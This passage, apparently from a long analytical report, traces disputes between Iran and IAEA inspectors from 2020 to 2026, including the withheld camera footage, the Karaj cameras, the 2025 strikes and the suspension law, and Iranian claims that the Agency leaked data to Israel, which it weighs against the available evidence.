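Fassihi and Sanger (2020), in *Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors*, described the law as a response to the assassination. The killing helps explain the law's timing, but its stated aim was sanctions relief. Every condition in the law's article on inspections is economic: normal banking, unobstructed oil exports, and the return of the proceeds to Iran. Only one provision concerned physical protection, and it would not have affected what inspectors saw. It required the atomic energy organisation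 to follow the standards of Iran's Passive Defence Organisation, which deals with protecting sites from attack, when choosing where to install new centrifuges.

Iran's own explanatory note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), also argued mostly from the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to make up for it. In the note, Iran complained that international organisations had met Fakhrizadeh's killing and the sabotage at Natanz with silence, but it did not accuse inspectors of leaking. It promised to reverse its measures if the other parties removed the sanctions. This would have been an odd promise if parliament had believed that inspectors were helping assassins, because an inspector who leaked before sanctions relief could leak after it. A government might knowingly accept that risk for a large enough economic gain, but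 Iran did not present its promise that way.

President Hassan Rouhani called the law "damaging for diplomacy", and his government had lobbied against it. The Washington Institute's *Iran's New Nuclear Law* judged the law as much theatre as reality, because parliament had a relatively small role in foreign policy. The government nevertheless carried out the article on inspections when the two months were up.

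### Recordings that stayed in Iran

On 15 February 2021 Iran told the Agency that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. These included the Additional Protocol, the monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing and modified Code 3.1. Grossi objected the next day that Code 3.1 was a legal obligation, which Iran could not change or suspend on its own. He then went to Tehran, where on 21 February he and Salehi, who was again head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, announced a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" of up to three months. The IAEA's *Joint statement by the Vice-President of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) is only a few sentences long. *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) notes that the details were in an annex that neither side published.

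Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran had until then handed over recordings daily and weekly (DW, *Iran stops sharing nuclear site footage*). Under the new arrangement the Agency's cameras and instruments kept running, but the storage media stayed in Iran and the Agency could not examine them. Murphy (2021), in *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire*, compared the system to a black box. The Agency sealed the media, so Iranian officials would probably leave a sign if they opened them. From September 2021 Iran added its own seals, so neither side could open the media unnoticed.

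Iran said it would give the Agency the recordings if it obtained sanctions relief within three months, and would otherwise erase them. Salehi said on state television that Iran would then remove the cameras as well, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021). Members of parliament thought even this gave the Agency too much, and complained to the judiciary that the arrangement was "a clear violation of the law", according to the Crisis Group, which studies conflicts.

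Because the footage was kept in sealed containers in Iran, it could not leak from the Agency's offices in Vienna. A government worried about spies in the Agency might well have asked for this arrangement, but Iran used it to bargain over sanctions. The Agency kept a chance of reconstructing events later but lost timely warning, which is the purpose of safeguards. If Iran had moved centrifuge parts to a secret plant in March 2021, inspectors would have learned of it from the recordings only when Iran chose to release them.

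The arrangement then weakened in stages. On 24 May Grossi and Salehi agreed to keep the equipment recording for another month. Four days later Iran wrote that the understanding had expired, but that it would keep the data for the time being. The extra month ended on 24 June, the day after the attack on Karaj. Iran did not answer Grossi's letters about what would happen next, and the Agency had only informal indications that the cameras were still running. Iran said publicly that it had made no decision to erase the recordings, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran says 'no decision' taken to erase N-site tapes*.

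Under the Agency's standard practice, equipment that does not regularly send data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months. That period ended around 24 August 2021, with Iran still not replying. On 12 September Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media. The inspectors did so between 20 and 22 September everywhere except at the Karaj workshop.

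The Agency was still asking for the recordings in 2023. In its June 2023 note, Iran replied that a joint statement of March 2023 did not cover the data from February 2021 to June 2022, and that the 2020 law had ended all such measures. Iran had therefore not handed over the footage or announced that it had carried out its threat to erase it.

### The cameras at Karaj

Iran took down the Agency's four cameras at Karaj after the attack of 23 June. It first said it had foiled the attack, but in October Eslami said the attack had "severely damaged" the site, according to a summary of Agence France-Presse's *Iran Urges UN Watchdog To Condemn Nuclear Site "Sabotage"* (2021). The Agency asked on 9 July and again in August to see the cameras. Iran showed them to inspectors on 4 September at a site belonging to its atomic energy organisation. One was in pieces, another was badly damaged, and the other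 two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and put the media under seal without examining them. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the remains.

Eslami explained the removal of the cameras a few days later, after a meeting with members of parliament. He said there was no need for the cameras because the other parties to the JCPOA had not kept their commitments. The Independent reported his remarks and said they seemed meant for an Iranian audience. In those remarks, he did not suggest that Iran suspected the cameras themselves.

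Later that month Iran gave a different reason for refusing to let the cameras be replaced. On 26 September it turned away inspectors who had brought new cameras to the workshop. Grossi said in a report that day that this breached the agreement made two weeks earlier. Gharibabadi replied that Karaj was still under "security and judicial investigations". He said the agreement covered only "identified equipment", a phrase both sides had chosen in order to leave Karaj out. Grossi insisted that nobody had excluded any site. The published wording does not list the equipment, so it does not settle the point. Iran refused the inspectors entry twice more in October.

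In a note of 28 October 2021, Iran told the Agency that its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to attack the complex, and that such investigations usually take a long time. Iran asked the Agency to waive the legal immunity of the Agency's property so that investigators could examine the cameras. It did not explain how a camera might have helped the attackers. Someone could have tampered with a camera before it reached the workshop, or hacked into it to watch the room. Agence France-Presse, as carried by SpaceWar, reported a suspicion in Iran that hackers had gained access.

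Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea in his report of November 2021. He explained that the Agency buys commercially available cameras, checks them on delivery and keeps them under continuous control afterwards. He would not waive their immunity, but he offered to let Iranian officials inspect them with Agency inspectors present. At a press conference on 17 December, he held up a camera of the same type and called the accusation "absurd". According to *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022), he said nobody could tamper with such cameras.

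His point about custody is a fair answer to the first possibility, tampering before delivery, but a weaker answer to the second, hacking. Anyone can buy this kind of camera, so an attacker could study one, and few engineers would promise that any electronic device is impossible to break into. However, the recordings from Karaj had stayed on storage media in Iran since February, so there should have been no regular transmission to Vienna for a hacker to intercept. Iran never produced evidence for its suspicion, as Daily Sabah (2021) noted, and the attackers could have learned about the workshop in many other ways.

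Iran and the Agency reached an agreement on 15 December 2021. According to Grossi's report of that day, they would continue to work on the open safeguards questions. The Agency would provide a sample camera and technical information on 19 December for Iranian security and judicial officials to analyse in front of inspectors, and would install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. Iranian media claimed that the Agency had also agreed to condemn the attack, according to Iran International, but the terms in Grossi's report include no such promise. The United States had said it would call a special meeting of the Board if Iran did not give way by the end of the year.

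According to IRNA (2021), Kamalvandi presented the examination of the camera as a way to address Iran's fear that saboteurs might use such equipment. Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reported that the work began on the agreed day. By early January the new cameras were in place, and Iran had accepted the same kind of equipment that it had suspected two months before. It does not appear to have published any findings. Its officials may have concluded that the model was safe, or the government may have wanted to avoid the Board meeting regardless of what the examination found.

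Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the attack had destroyed the missing recordings. But the Agency had noted that the remains of the camera included no fragments of the recording unit or its storage medium, and Grossi called the disappearance "very strange". The footage might have shown the attack, so Iranian investigators also had good reason to want it.

Iran also had a motive for keeping cameras out that was unrelated to sabotage, because without them the Agency could not count Iran's centrifuge parts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that the Karaj workshop had resumed production in August and had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. On 1 December the Agency confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow with 166 IR-6 machines, and Grossi thought it a "logical conclusion" that they came from Karaj. Officials told the newspaper that they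 had no evidence of Iran diverting centrifuges to secret work, but the settlement still left the Agency unable to count the parts, because Iran would hold the new recordings as well.

### The cameras of June 2022

On 8 June 2022, as the Board was about to vote on a resolution about the uranium particles, Iran's atomic energy organisation announced that it would disconnect some of the Agency's cameras, along with instruments that measured enrichment and the flow of uranium. The Board passed the resolution that day. On 9 June, Grossi said Iran was removing 27 cameras that the Agency had installed under the JCPOA.

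The organisation's stated reason was that Iran had allowed this monitoring out of goodwill, but the Agency had failed to appreciate it and had treated it as a duty. The organisation added that cameras required by the safeguards agreement, about 80 per cent of the total, would keep running. The day before, Kamalvandi had accused Israeli agents of planting uranium, but the announcement, as Iran International reported it, did not claim that the 27 cameras were a security risk.

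For the Agency this was worse than the 2021 arrangement, because there were now no recordings that Iran might later release. After the joint statement of March 2023, the Agency reinstalled some cameras that May at workshops in Isfahan that make rotor tubes and bellows, but Iran kept the recordings from these cameras too.

### The inspectors of September 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Grossi said they made up about a third of the core group with the most experience of Iran. He called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. The inspectors had worked on the enrichment plants, so their removal affected the basic inspections that Iran had promised in 2021 to leave alone.

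Iran's foreign ministry spokesman explained the decision by saying that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had misused the Board for political purposes and that Iran had warned them of the consequences. When Iran rejected the two inspectors in 2010, it had objected to something they reported. This time its stated grievance was against the four governments, and the ministry did not accuse the inspectors of spying.

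## 2025: captured documents, air strikes and the suspension law

In June 2025 Iranian officials again accused the Agency of leaking information, and this time they claimed to have documents proving it. Within days Israel was bombing Iran's nuclear plants. By early July Iran had enacted a law suspending its cooperation with the Agency.

### The captured files

On 7 June Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, reported that Iranian agents had obtained an archive of secret papers on Israel's nuclear programme. Three days later another agency, Fars, quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source as saying the papers showed that the IAEA had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence through secret channels. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, which relayed the story, also reports Fars's claim that the Agency had given Israel the names of nuclear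 scientists who were later assassinated.

Iran could have supported this charge more easily than any earlier one. Letters have dates and signatures, so Iranian officials could have compared a copy found in Israel with their original. If the copy had markings that only the Agency adds, it would have been strong evidence that the letter had leaked from Vienna.

The first papers appeared on 12 June on an Iranian website, IranView24. Tasnim said they showed that Grossi had "fully implemented" Israel's orders, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Their contents were much more ordinary:

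| Document | Content | Bearing on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of 10 May 2016 | Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's ambassador to the Agency, asks to meet Grossi | Grossi chaired a group of nuclear exporting countries at the time and did not take over the IAEA until late 2019 |
| Emails about a university panel in November 2020 | Zafary-Odiz and an American academic discuss topics and dates | None: the emails concern a public event |
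| Records of Grossi's visits to Israel | Information that was already public | He also visited Tehran |
| Letters and emails between Grossi and Zafary-Odiz | Routine consultations | They show contact, but no transfer of Iranian information |

JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* describes the meeting request, and Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) gives its date. IranView24 claimed that one of the ambassador's correspondents, "Ali", represented the IAEA, but JNS found nothing to support this. The Jerusalem Post reported the visits and consultations, and concluded that nothing in the papers showed Grossi departing from his duty to weigh evidence neutrally. JNS and The Jerusalem Post are Israeli or pro-Israel outlets, but they would have found it hard to overlook an Iranian letter or a list of scientists.

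The emails reveal more about Israel's secrecy than about Iran. In one, quoted in Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, Zafary-Odiz says she is uncomfortable about sitting beside an academic who will discuss Israel's nuclear programme while she has to ignore it.

Iran made a specific claim about letters and names but published neither. It may have held back its best documents, perhaps to protect whoever supplied them.

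Iran and the Agency reached a new arrangement in Cairo that September. Some weeks later, Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, described more of the archive on television. He said that it included photographs and personal details of Grossi and his family, and that these showed Israel had spied on the Agency. He also claimed that Iran had given its missile units the coordinates of Israeli sites from the files and had struck some of those sites in June, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*.

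Khatib's version is more plausible than the claim that Grossi took orders. If Israel was spying on the Agency, it could have obtained Iranian letters without help from anyone in Vienna. But family photographs are poor evidence that a spy had reached the safeguards files.

On 9 June, the day before Fars published the claim about letters and names, Grossi said the archive "seems to refer" to the Soreq research centre in Israel, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran's alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. The Agency inspects Soreq, so the stolen papers may have included Israel's safeguards information. Salem reported in *Iran's president approves law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* that the Agency denies collaborating with Israel, but Grossi does not appear to have answered the specific claim about letters and names.

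At the same press conference, Grossi accused Iran of having collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents several years earlier. The Agency had told member states on 31 May that it had "conclusive evidence" of this, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*. If he was right, at least one government had obtained the Agency's secrets, and it would be rash to assume that Israel could not do the same.

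### Design pages taken from Fordow

The best-documented lapse by inspectors in 2025 took place a month before the war, and Iranian officials emphasized it far less than the captured files. On 14 May inspectors at Fordow used pages from the plant's design information questionnaire. They should have returned the pages to the Agency's working place at the plant, but they took some of them to Vienna. The Agency gave the pages back on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight. It described the episode in its 3 September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

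The United States bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the pages, which described part of the plant's interior, were returned. The Agency maintains that they contained nothing that compromised Fordow's security and that its inspectors did not breach confidentiality. Outsiders cannot check the first claim without seeing the pages. The second is plausible if only authorised staff handled them in Vienna, but the papers were kept at the plant as a precaution, and the inspectors removed them by mistake.

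Iran objected to the two inspectors on 14 August, nearly two months after the bombing, saying they had breached the safeguards agreement. In the Agency's account of the letter, Iran did not claim that the pages had reached Israel or the United States. The Agency considered the removal of two experienced inspectors unjustified, although it still had 122 designated inspectors for Iran.

### From the Board's vote to the bombing

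On 12 June the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to meet its obligations amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to Press TV (2025), Iranian state television's English channel. JNS noted that the Board had not taken such a step for almost 20 years.

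Iran replied the same day by declaring the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Eslami said the site was already built and machine installation was starting, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. Instead of sending the plant's design questionnaire to Vienna, Iran told the Agency that inspectors could examine it at the facility. The Agency asked to visit the next day and Iran agreed, but Israel attacked early that morning and the Agency cancelled the visit.

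In November, Eslami said that inspectors had been due at one of the sites on the morning of the attack. This was true, but Israel is very unlikely to have chosen the date because of the visit. Iran had declared the plant less than a day before the attack began, and a campaign against nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders takes far longer than that to prepare.

The IAEA reported that inspectors had also visited the plant that makes fuel plates for a research reactor on 9 June, Fordow on 10 June and the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. Inspectors went to the enrichment plants so regularly that almost any attack would have followed a recent visit, but these dates too could look suspicious to someone who already distrusted the inspectors.

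The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and they ended on 24 June. The Agency later concluded that the war had affected seven declared facilities containing nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. It listed 13 other facilities as unaffected, including the Tehran Research Reactor and the Bushehr power plant. Israel and the United States therefore left alone many sites that inspectors knew well, but Israel also hit centrifuge workshops, including two buildings at Karaj, where Iran had removed the Agency's cameras three years earlier.

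On the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Both had reasonable concerns. Moving the uranium might protect it from the next raid, but declaring its new location would create the kind of record that Iran feared might leak.

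Israel also killed nuclear scientists. Iran put the number of Iranians killed at 935, while Human Rights Activists, a group in Washington, counted 1,190, including 436 civilians and 435 members of the security forces. Gambrell (2025) reported both totals in *Iran's president suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* but gave no separate figure for scientists. In August Eslami said that the murdered scientists had no military affiliations and called on the Agency to condemn their killing, according to Iran International. He did not accuse the Agency in that statement of having identified them.

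### Eslami's wartime letters

Eslami wrote to Grossi on 13, 19, 21 and 22 June. The Agency circulated the letters to all member states at Iran's request as INFCIRC/1301, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

His main complaint was Grossi's inaction. In the first letter he said Iran had repeatedly warned Grossi of Israeli threats, and that Grossi's failure to act on the warnings or condemn the attack could count as "a kind of consent". By 21 June he was accusing Grossi of "illegal participation in these aggressions". The next day he threatened to pursue Grossi's "inaction and accomplice" through international authorities.

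On 13 June Grossi had reminded the Board of resolutions that describe an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the UN Charter, and said that such facilities must never be attacked. This was not the condemnation of Israel that Eslami wanted.

One of Eslami's complaints did concern information. He objected to Grossi's remark that "very, very destructive force" would be needed to affect something, presumably one of Iran's buried plants, and said that Israel had misused such statements. But Grossi had made the remark in public, and Israeli planners would already have known that a plant under a mountain was hard to destroy.

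Eslami did not claim in any of the four letters that inspectors or Agency officials had passed on confidential data. Fars had published the claim about letters and scientists' names only three days before Eslami's first letter, and a formal protest to the Director General, which every member state would later read, was an obvious place to raise it. Eslami may have left the matter to the Foreign Ministry, which Fars said would take "firm diplomatic steps", or he may not have seen the papers. Iran's official complaint about the war was that the Agency had failed to condemn it, while the charge of leaking came mainly through news agencies, television and members of parliament.

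### The fuel plant

Eslami made that charge himself on 16 November 2025, a few days before the Board was to discuss another resolution on Iran. He told a conference on international law in Tehran that Israel had first struck the plant that makes fuel plates for the Tehran Research Reactor. Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025) quotes him as adding that information about the plant's location "was held only by the IAEA".

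The Russian agency Sputnik quoted him differently. In *Iranian official accuses IAEA of tipping Israel off about nuclear sites* (2025), he makes the much weaker claim that information about the plant was "available to the IAEA". He adds that the IAEA had helped to equip a test room in the building and that "exactly that room" was attacked. He asks how Israel could have struck so precisely without misusing the Agency's information.

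The stronger version cannot be literally true, because his own organisation ran the plant. Others besides Iran and a few inspectors also knew the plant existed. In September 2025 the Agency, which calls it the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant, told the Board that it no longer knew the status of the material "previously reported as being contained therein". This suggests that earlier reports to the Board had covered the plant, though they may not have given its exact location.

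Information about similar sites was also public. *Fuel Fabrication Laboratory (FFL)*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, cites a 2004 IAEA report on a laboratory where Iran could make small amounts of reactor fuel, and a 2021 IAEA report on uranium metal produced there. This laboratory may not be the building Eslami meant, so the profile does not settle the question, but it shows that outsiders had been following Iran's work on reactor fuel for two decades.

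The order of the strikes is also uncertain. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (3)* (2025) lists four buildings damaged at the Isfahan complex on 13 June, including "a reactor fuel manufacturing plant", so Israel did hit a fuel plant on the first day. However, the update does not identify which building was hit first, and the IAEA lists a Fuel Manufacturing Plant separately from the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant.

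Eslami's claim about the test room deserves the most attention. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* surveys the damage at Isfahan and other sites using commercial satellite images, but such images cannot show what a room is for. If a bomb was aimed at that room, someone must have told Israel about it. But the people who designed the building, installed its equipment or worked there also knew about the room, and Eslami gave no reason to rule them out. To support his case, he would need to show that the strike had singled out the room, perhaps with photographs of the damage, and that few people outside the Agency knew what was in it. He did neither, according to reports of his speech.

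### What the suspension law requires

Parliament passed the suspension law on 25 June, the day after the fighting stopped. News On AIR's *Iran approves bill suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025) reports that 221 of the 223 members present voted for it, one voted against and one abstained. Other outlets called the vote unanimous. The Guardian Council approved the law the next day, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into effect on 2 July.

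State television quoted the law as ordering the government to "immediately suspend all cooperation" with the Agency under the safeguards agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* lists bans on new surveillance cameras, access for inspectors and reports to the Agency.

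The suspension lasts until Iran's conditions are met. Jagonews24, a Bangladeshi news site, gives two:

- the full security of Iran's nuclear centres and scientists, as determined by the Supreme National Security Council in accordance with the UN Charter;
- full recognition of Iran's right to peaceful enrichment, which Iran derives from Article IV of the NPT.

Shafaq News' *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation* (2025) also mentions respect for Iran's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Iran's atomic energy organisation must report on whether the conditions have been met, and the Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs, must approve the finding. The government must report to parliament and the council every three months.

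Any future inspection needs the council's approval, according to Reuters' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). This made the new law more flexible than the one of December 2020, which set a deadline and carried criminal penalties for officials. The council could admit inspectors to one plant and refuse them at another without asking parliament to amend the law.

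The law's conditions also differed from those of 2020, when parliament had demanded the return of banking and oil trade. Parliament now made access depend on the safety of scientists. The speaker, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, called the Agency "an enabler of war and aggression". Even so, none of the reported conditions requires the Agency to investigate a leak, restrict who reads Iranian files or change its inspectors' equipment, as a parliament mainly worried about leaks might have demanded.

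The condition on security is also largely outside the Agency's power. Even if its staff kept every Iranian secret, the Agency could not stop Israel or the United States from bombing again. The second condition is a political demand that Iran had been making for years, and the Agency could not meet it alone either.

The law left Iran inside the NPT. A day after it took effect, Araghchi said that Iran remained committed to the treaty and to its safeguards agreement. Gambrell noted that experts had feared Iran would go further by ending all cooperation, leaving the treaty and rushing to build a bomb. The Agency said that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi told the Board in September that a national law could create obligations only within the country, according to the IAEA (2025). In the Agency's view, Iran therefore still had to give it reports and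 access, whatever the council decided.

### The charges from parliament

Some members of parliament were much blunter than Eslami had been in his letters. On 28 June, at a funeral for commanders and scientists killed in the war, the deputy speaker, Hamid Reza Haji Babaei, announced that Iran would bar Grossi from its nuclear sites and remove surveillance cameras. His stated reason was that Israel had obtained "sensitive data" about the facilities, according to Dnevni avaz, a Bosnian newspaper, citing Iran's Mehr agency. He does not appear to have said what the data was or how a camera had revealed it. The day before, Araghchi had called Grossi's insistence on visiting the bombed sites "possibly even malign in intent", according to The Times of Israel's *Argentina accuses Iran of threatening IAEA head Grossi*.

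On 14 July Mahmoud Nabavian, vice-chairman of parliament's national security committee, said that Iran had found "spying chips" in inspectors' shoes during visits to nuclear sites. He also said that Grossi had given Iran's reports to Israel, and that Iran had evidence of this among ten million documents taken from Israel. The Saudi newspaper Okaz's summary of his interview with Fars did not date the discovery, name any inspector or describe the chips.

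A hidden transmitter would have been the most direct proof of spying Iran had ever found. Iran could have shown it to the Board, or at least refused the inspector wearing the shoes. But when Iran objected to two inspectors a month later, the only reason the Agency recorded was the pages from Fordow.

Nabavian also weakened his own case by saying that outsiders usually discover places like the Natanz plant through American satellites or intelligence services, neither of which depends on a leak from the Agency. He had a stronger complaint that confidential reports appeared in newspapers before the Agency had discussed them, which Iran had been saying since 2005.

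### Departure and partial return

The Agency's inspectors stayed in Tehran throughout the war but did no inspections, because both sides had agreed to suspend them for safety reasons. The last inspectors left on 4 July, according to The National's *UN nuclear inspectors leave Iran* (2025). The Stimson Center says Iran expelled them. The Agency says it had decided by the end of June to withdraw them because of the danger, and an unnamed diplomat told Gambrell on 2 July that Iran had not asked them to leave. The Agency's account therefore seems better supported, although the new law had given its staff little reason to stay.

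By the end of July, verification of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue, because the Agency aims to detect within one month if enough for a bomb has gone missing, and nobody had checked the material since before the war. On 14 August Iran proposed that inspectors request access to undamaged plants case by case. For the damaged plants, it would send a report within a month of an agreement and then negotiate what cooperation should follow. Grossi replied that inspections must follow the existing safeguards agreement, but he offered to revise how the Agency inspected each facility to take Iran's security concerns into account.

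Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September that set out procedures for inspections and notifications at all declared facilities. The Agency would continue to give advance notice at the undamaged plants, and Iran would supply a report on the bombed ones "at the earliest possible time". Technical staff from both sides would review the inspection methods at each facility. This review came closer than anything in the suspension law to a practical answer to Iran's fear of attack, since it could have changed what inspectors recorded or carried away.

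The arrangement produced some visits, which the IAEA described in its November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had already returned to Bushehr at the end of August, before the Cairo meeting. On 10 and 11 September the Agency gave notice of eleven visits to undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but at first Iran allowed only the one to the Tehran Research Reactor. It later opened three more facilities in Tehran. On 12 November a team was travelling to Isfahan to visit undamaged facilities there. Inspectors had still not entered any of the bombed plants, and Iran had not supplied the report on them.

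Meanwhile, a dispute over sanctions was undoing the arrangement. Britain, France and Germany had triggered the 2015 nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure, which allowed a party to restore UN sanctions if it found Iran in breach. On 20 September the Supreme National Security Council said the move would "effectively suspend" cooperation with the Agency, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran says cooperation with IAEA suspended after European move on UN sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September. Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) noted that the details of Iran's response were unclear.

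They remained unclear for weeks. On 20 October the council's secretary, Ali Larijani, said that Iran had cancelled the Cairo arrangement, according to Iran Watch (2025). But Iran had not officially notified the Agency by 12 November, and it continued to admit inspectors to some plants. On 11 November it told the Agency that any cooperation depended on the council's decision, but it also noted that inspectors had made 11 visits since the end of August and suggested that a cooperative approach would allow more. Iran was apparently using access as a bargaining tool, as it had used the recordings in 2021.

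The Board passed another resolution on Iran later that month. Araghchi then declared the Cairo arrangement officially terminated, according to headlines published by Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) on 24 November. He blamed the United States and the three European governments for its end. Eslami had accused the Agency of giving away the fuel plant about a week before, but Araghchi cited the Board's vote as his reason for ending the arrangement.

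## 2026: a second war and a reward for nuclear information

In the autumn of 2025 Iran was still admitting inspectors to several undamaged plants. A year later they were visiting only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. By then Iran was arguing against inspections on grounds that did not depend on anyone at the IAEA breaking a rule.

### The war and the tunnels at Isfahan

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, along with the head of the Revolutionary Guards and senior officials involved in the nuclear and security programmes, as Bloomberg reported in *Iran Asks UN to Condemn $20 Million US Bounty for Nuclear Info*, published by Mint.

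News agencies differ on whether the attackers struck nuclear sites again. Agence France-Presse, in The New Indian Express' *Iran slams US's 'repugnant' USD 20 million reward for nuclear info* (2026), reported new strikes on nuclear sites during the most intense phase of the war, though the scale of the damage was unclear. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both accounts could be right if the new strikes were small. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the Agency has repeatedly asked to see the facilities hit in 2026.

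Grossi told the Board on 2 March that the Agency had concentrated on possible radiological emergencies when the war began (IAEA, 2026). On 8 June, he told the Board that he had already described the conflict's "detrimental effect" on safeguards (IAEA, 2026).

In March, within weeks of the first strikes, Grossi also said the Agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Reuters recalled the remark in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi's statement is close to targeting information, because it connects a particular site with the material the attackers most wanted to keep from Iran.

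The tunnels were no secret, since Israel and the United States had targeted them in June 2025. Grossi added the Agency's opinion of what they contained. As Reuters reported the remark, he did not give the material's weight, say where in the tunnels it was or describe the entrances. He was stating a belief, because inspectors had not been able to check the material since the 2025 war. The American and Israeli governments presumably had their own estimates, so they may have learned little from the remark except that the Agency agreed.

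Even so, Iran has grounds to object to such remarks. If Grossi's belief came partly from the inspectors' records, it is hard to see how he could share it with the press under the confidentiality rule in Article 5 of the safeguards agreement. In June 2025 Eslami had protested over a remark that revealed much less, about the force needed to destroy a buried plant. But a Director General whose inspectors cannot enter a site has few ways to press for access besides saying publicly what is missing and where it may be.

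### A memorandum and a vote

In mid-June Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding that set out broad agreements in principle to end the war. Grossi then said that inspections would go ahead and that the details were being worked out, according to a 24 June Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

Whatever its terms, the memorandum did not get inspectors into the bombed plants or end the war. In November American and Iranian officials were still holding indirect talks about a new ceasefire, and Araghchi had said that talks on the nuclear programme would come later.

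Iran's position had hardened by the Board's September meeting. On 9 September Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reported that Iran considered it "irrational" to expect normal safeguards under continuing attack and "materially impracticable" to carry them out. At the same meeting, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) expressed full support for the Agency's "professional, independent and impartial work", although Iran disputes that the Agency is independent or impartial.

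According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, the Board also voted that month, over Chinese and Russian objections, to report Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The source is a newsletter, and neither Reuters nor the Associated Press mentioned the vote in their main reports on the November dispute, so the evidence for the referral is weaker than for the year's other events. If the vote took place as described, it would not have reassured a government worried about who reads the Agency's findings, because it sent the case to a second body on which the United States sits, and where it has a veto.

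### Eslami's charge against Grossi

In November 2025, Eslami accused the Agency of disclosing information about the fuel plant. A year later, he told the Russian broadcaster RT that its Director General, Grossi, had in effect become a part of Iran's enemy and its obedient follower, and was passing information to it. He added that such conduct abused the powers of international organisations and exposed structural weaknesses in the UN Charter and the NPT. Anadolu Agency's *İran* reported the interview on 5 November.

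The Agency did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). It would have had trouble investigating the charge because, in the two news agencies' accounts, Eslami did not say what document Grossi had allegedly passed on, when, or which site it concerned. His earlier claim about the fuel plant had at least involved a particular room that somebody could examine. Eslami runs the organisation that deals with the Agency's inspectors, so if an Iranian file had been passed on, he should have been able to describe it.

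President Trump's threat to attack a mountain in Iran prompted the interview. Anadolu calls it Pickaxe Mountain, while Prensa Latina gives it an Arabic name and places it above the Strait of Hormuz, which looks like a mistake in translation. Trump had said that the United States could strike if it detected any activity there. That seems to rely on watching the mountain from outside, which requires nothing from Grossi.

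### The American offer

On 6 November the State Department offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The offer came from Rewards for Justice, a programme set up under a 1984 law against international terrorism. The terms quoted in UNN's *United States is offering up to $20 million for information* covered facilities, equipment and "associated personnel, including members of academia", and the movement of any of them.

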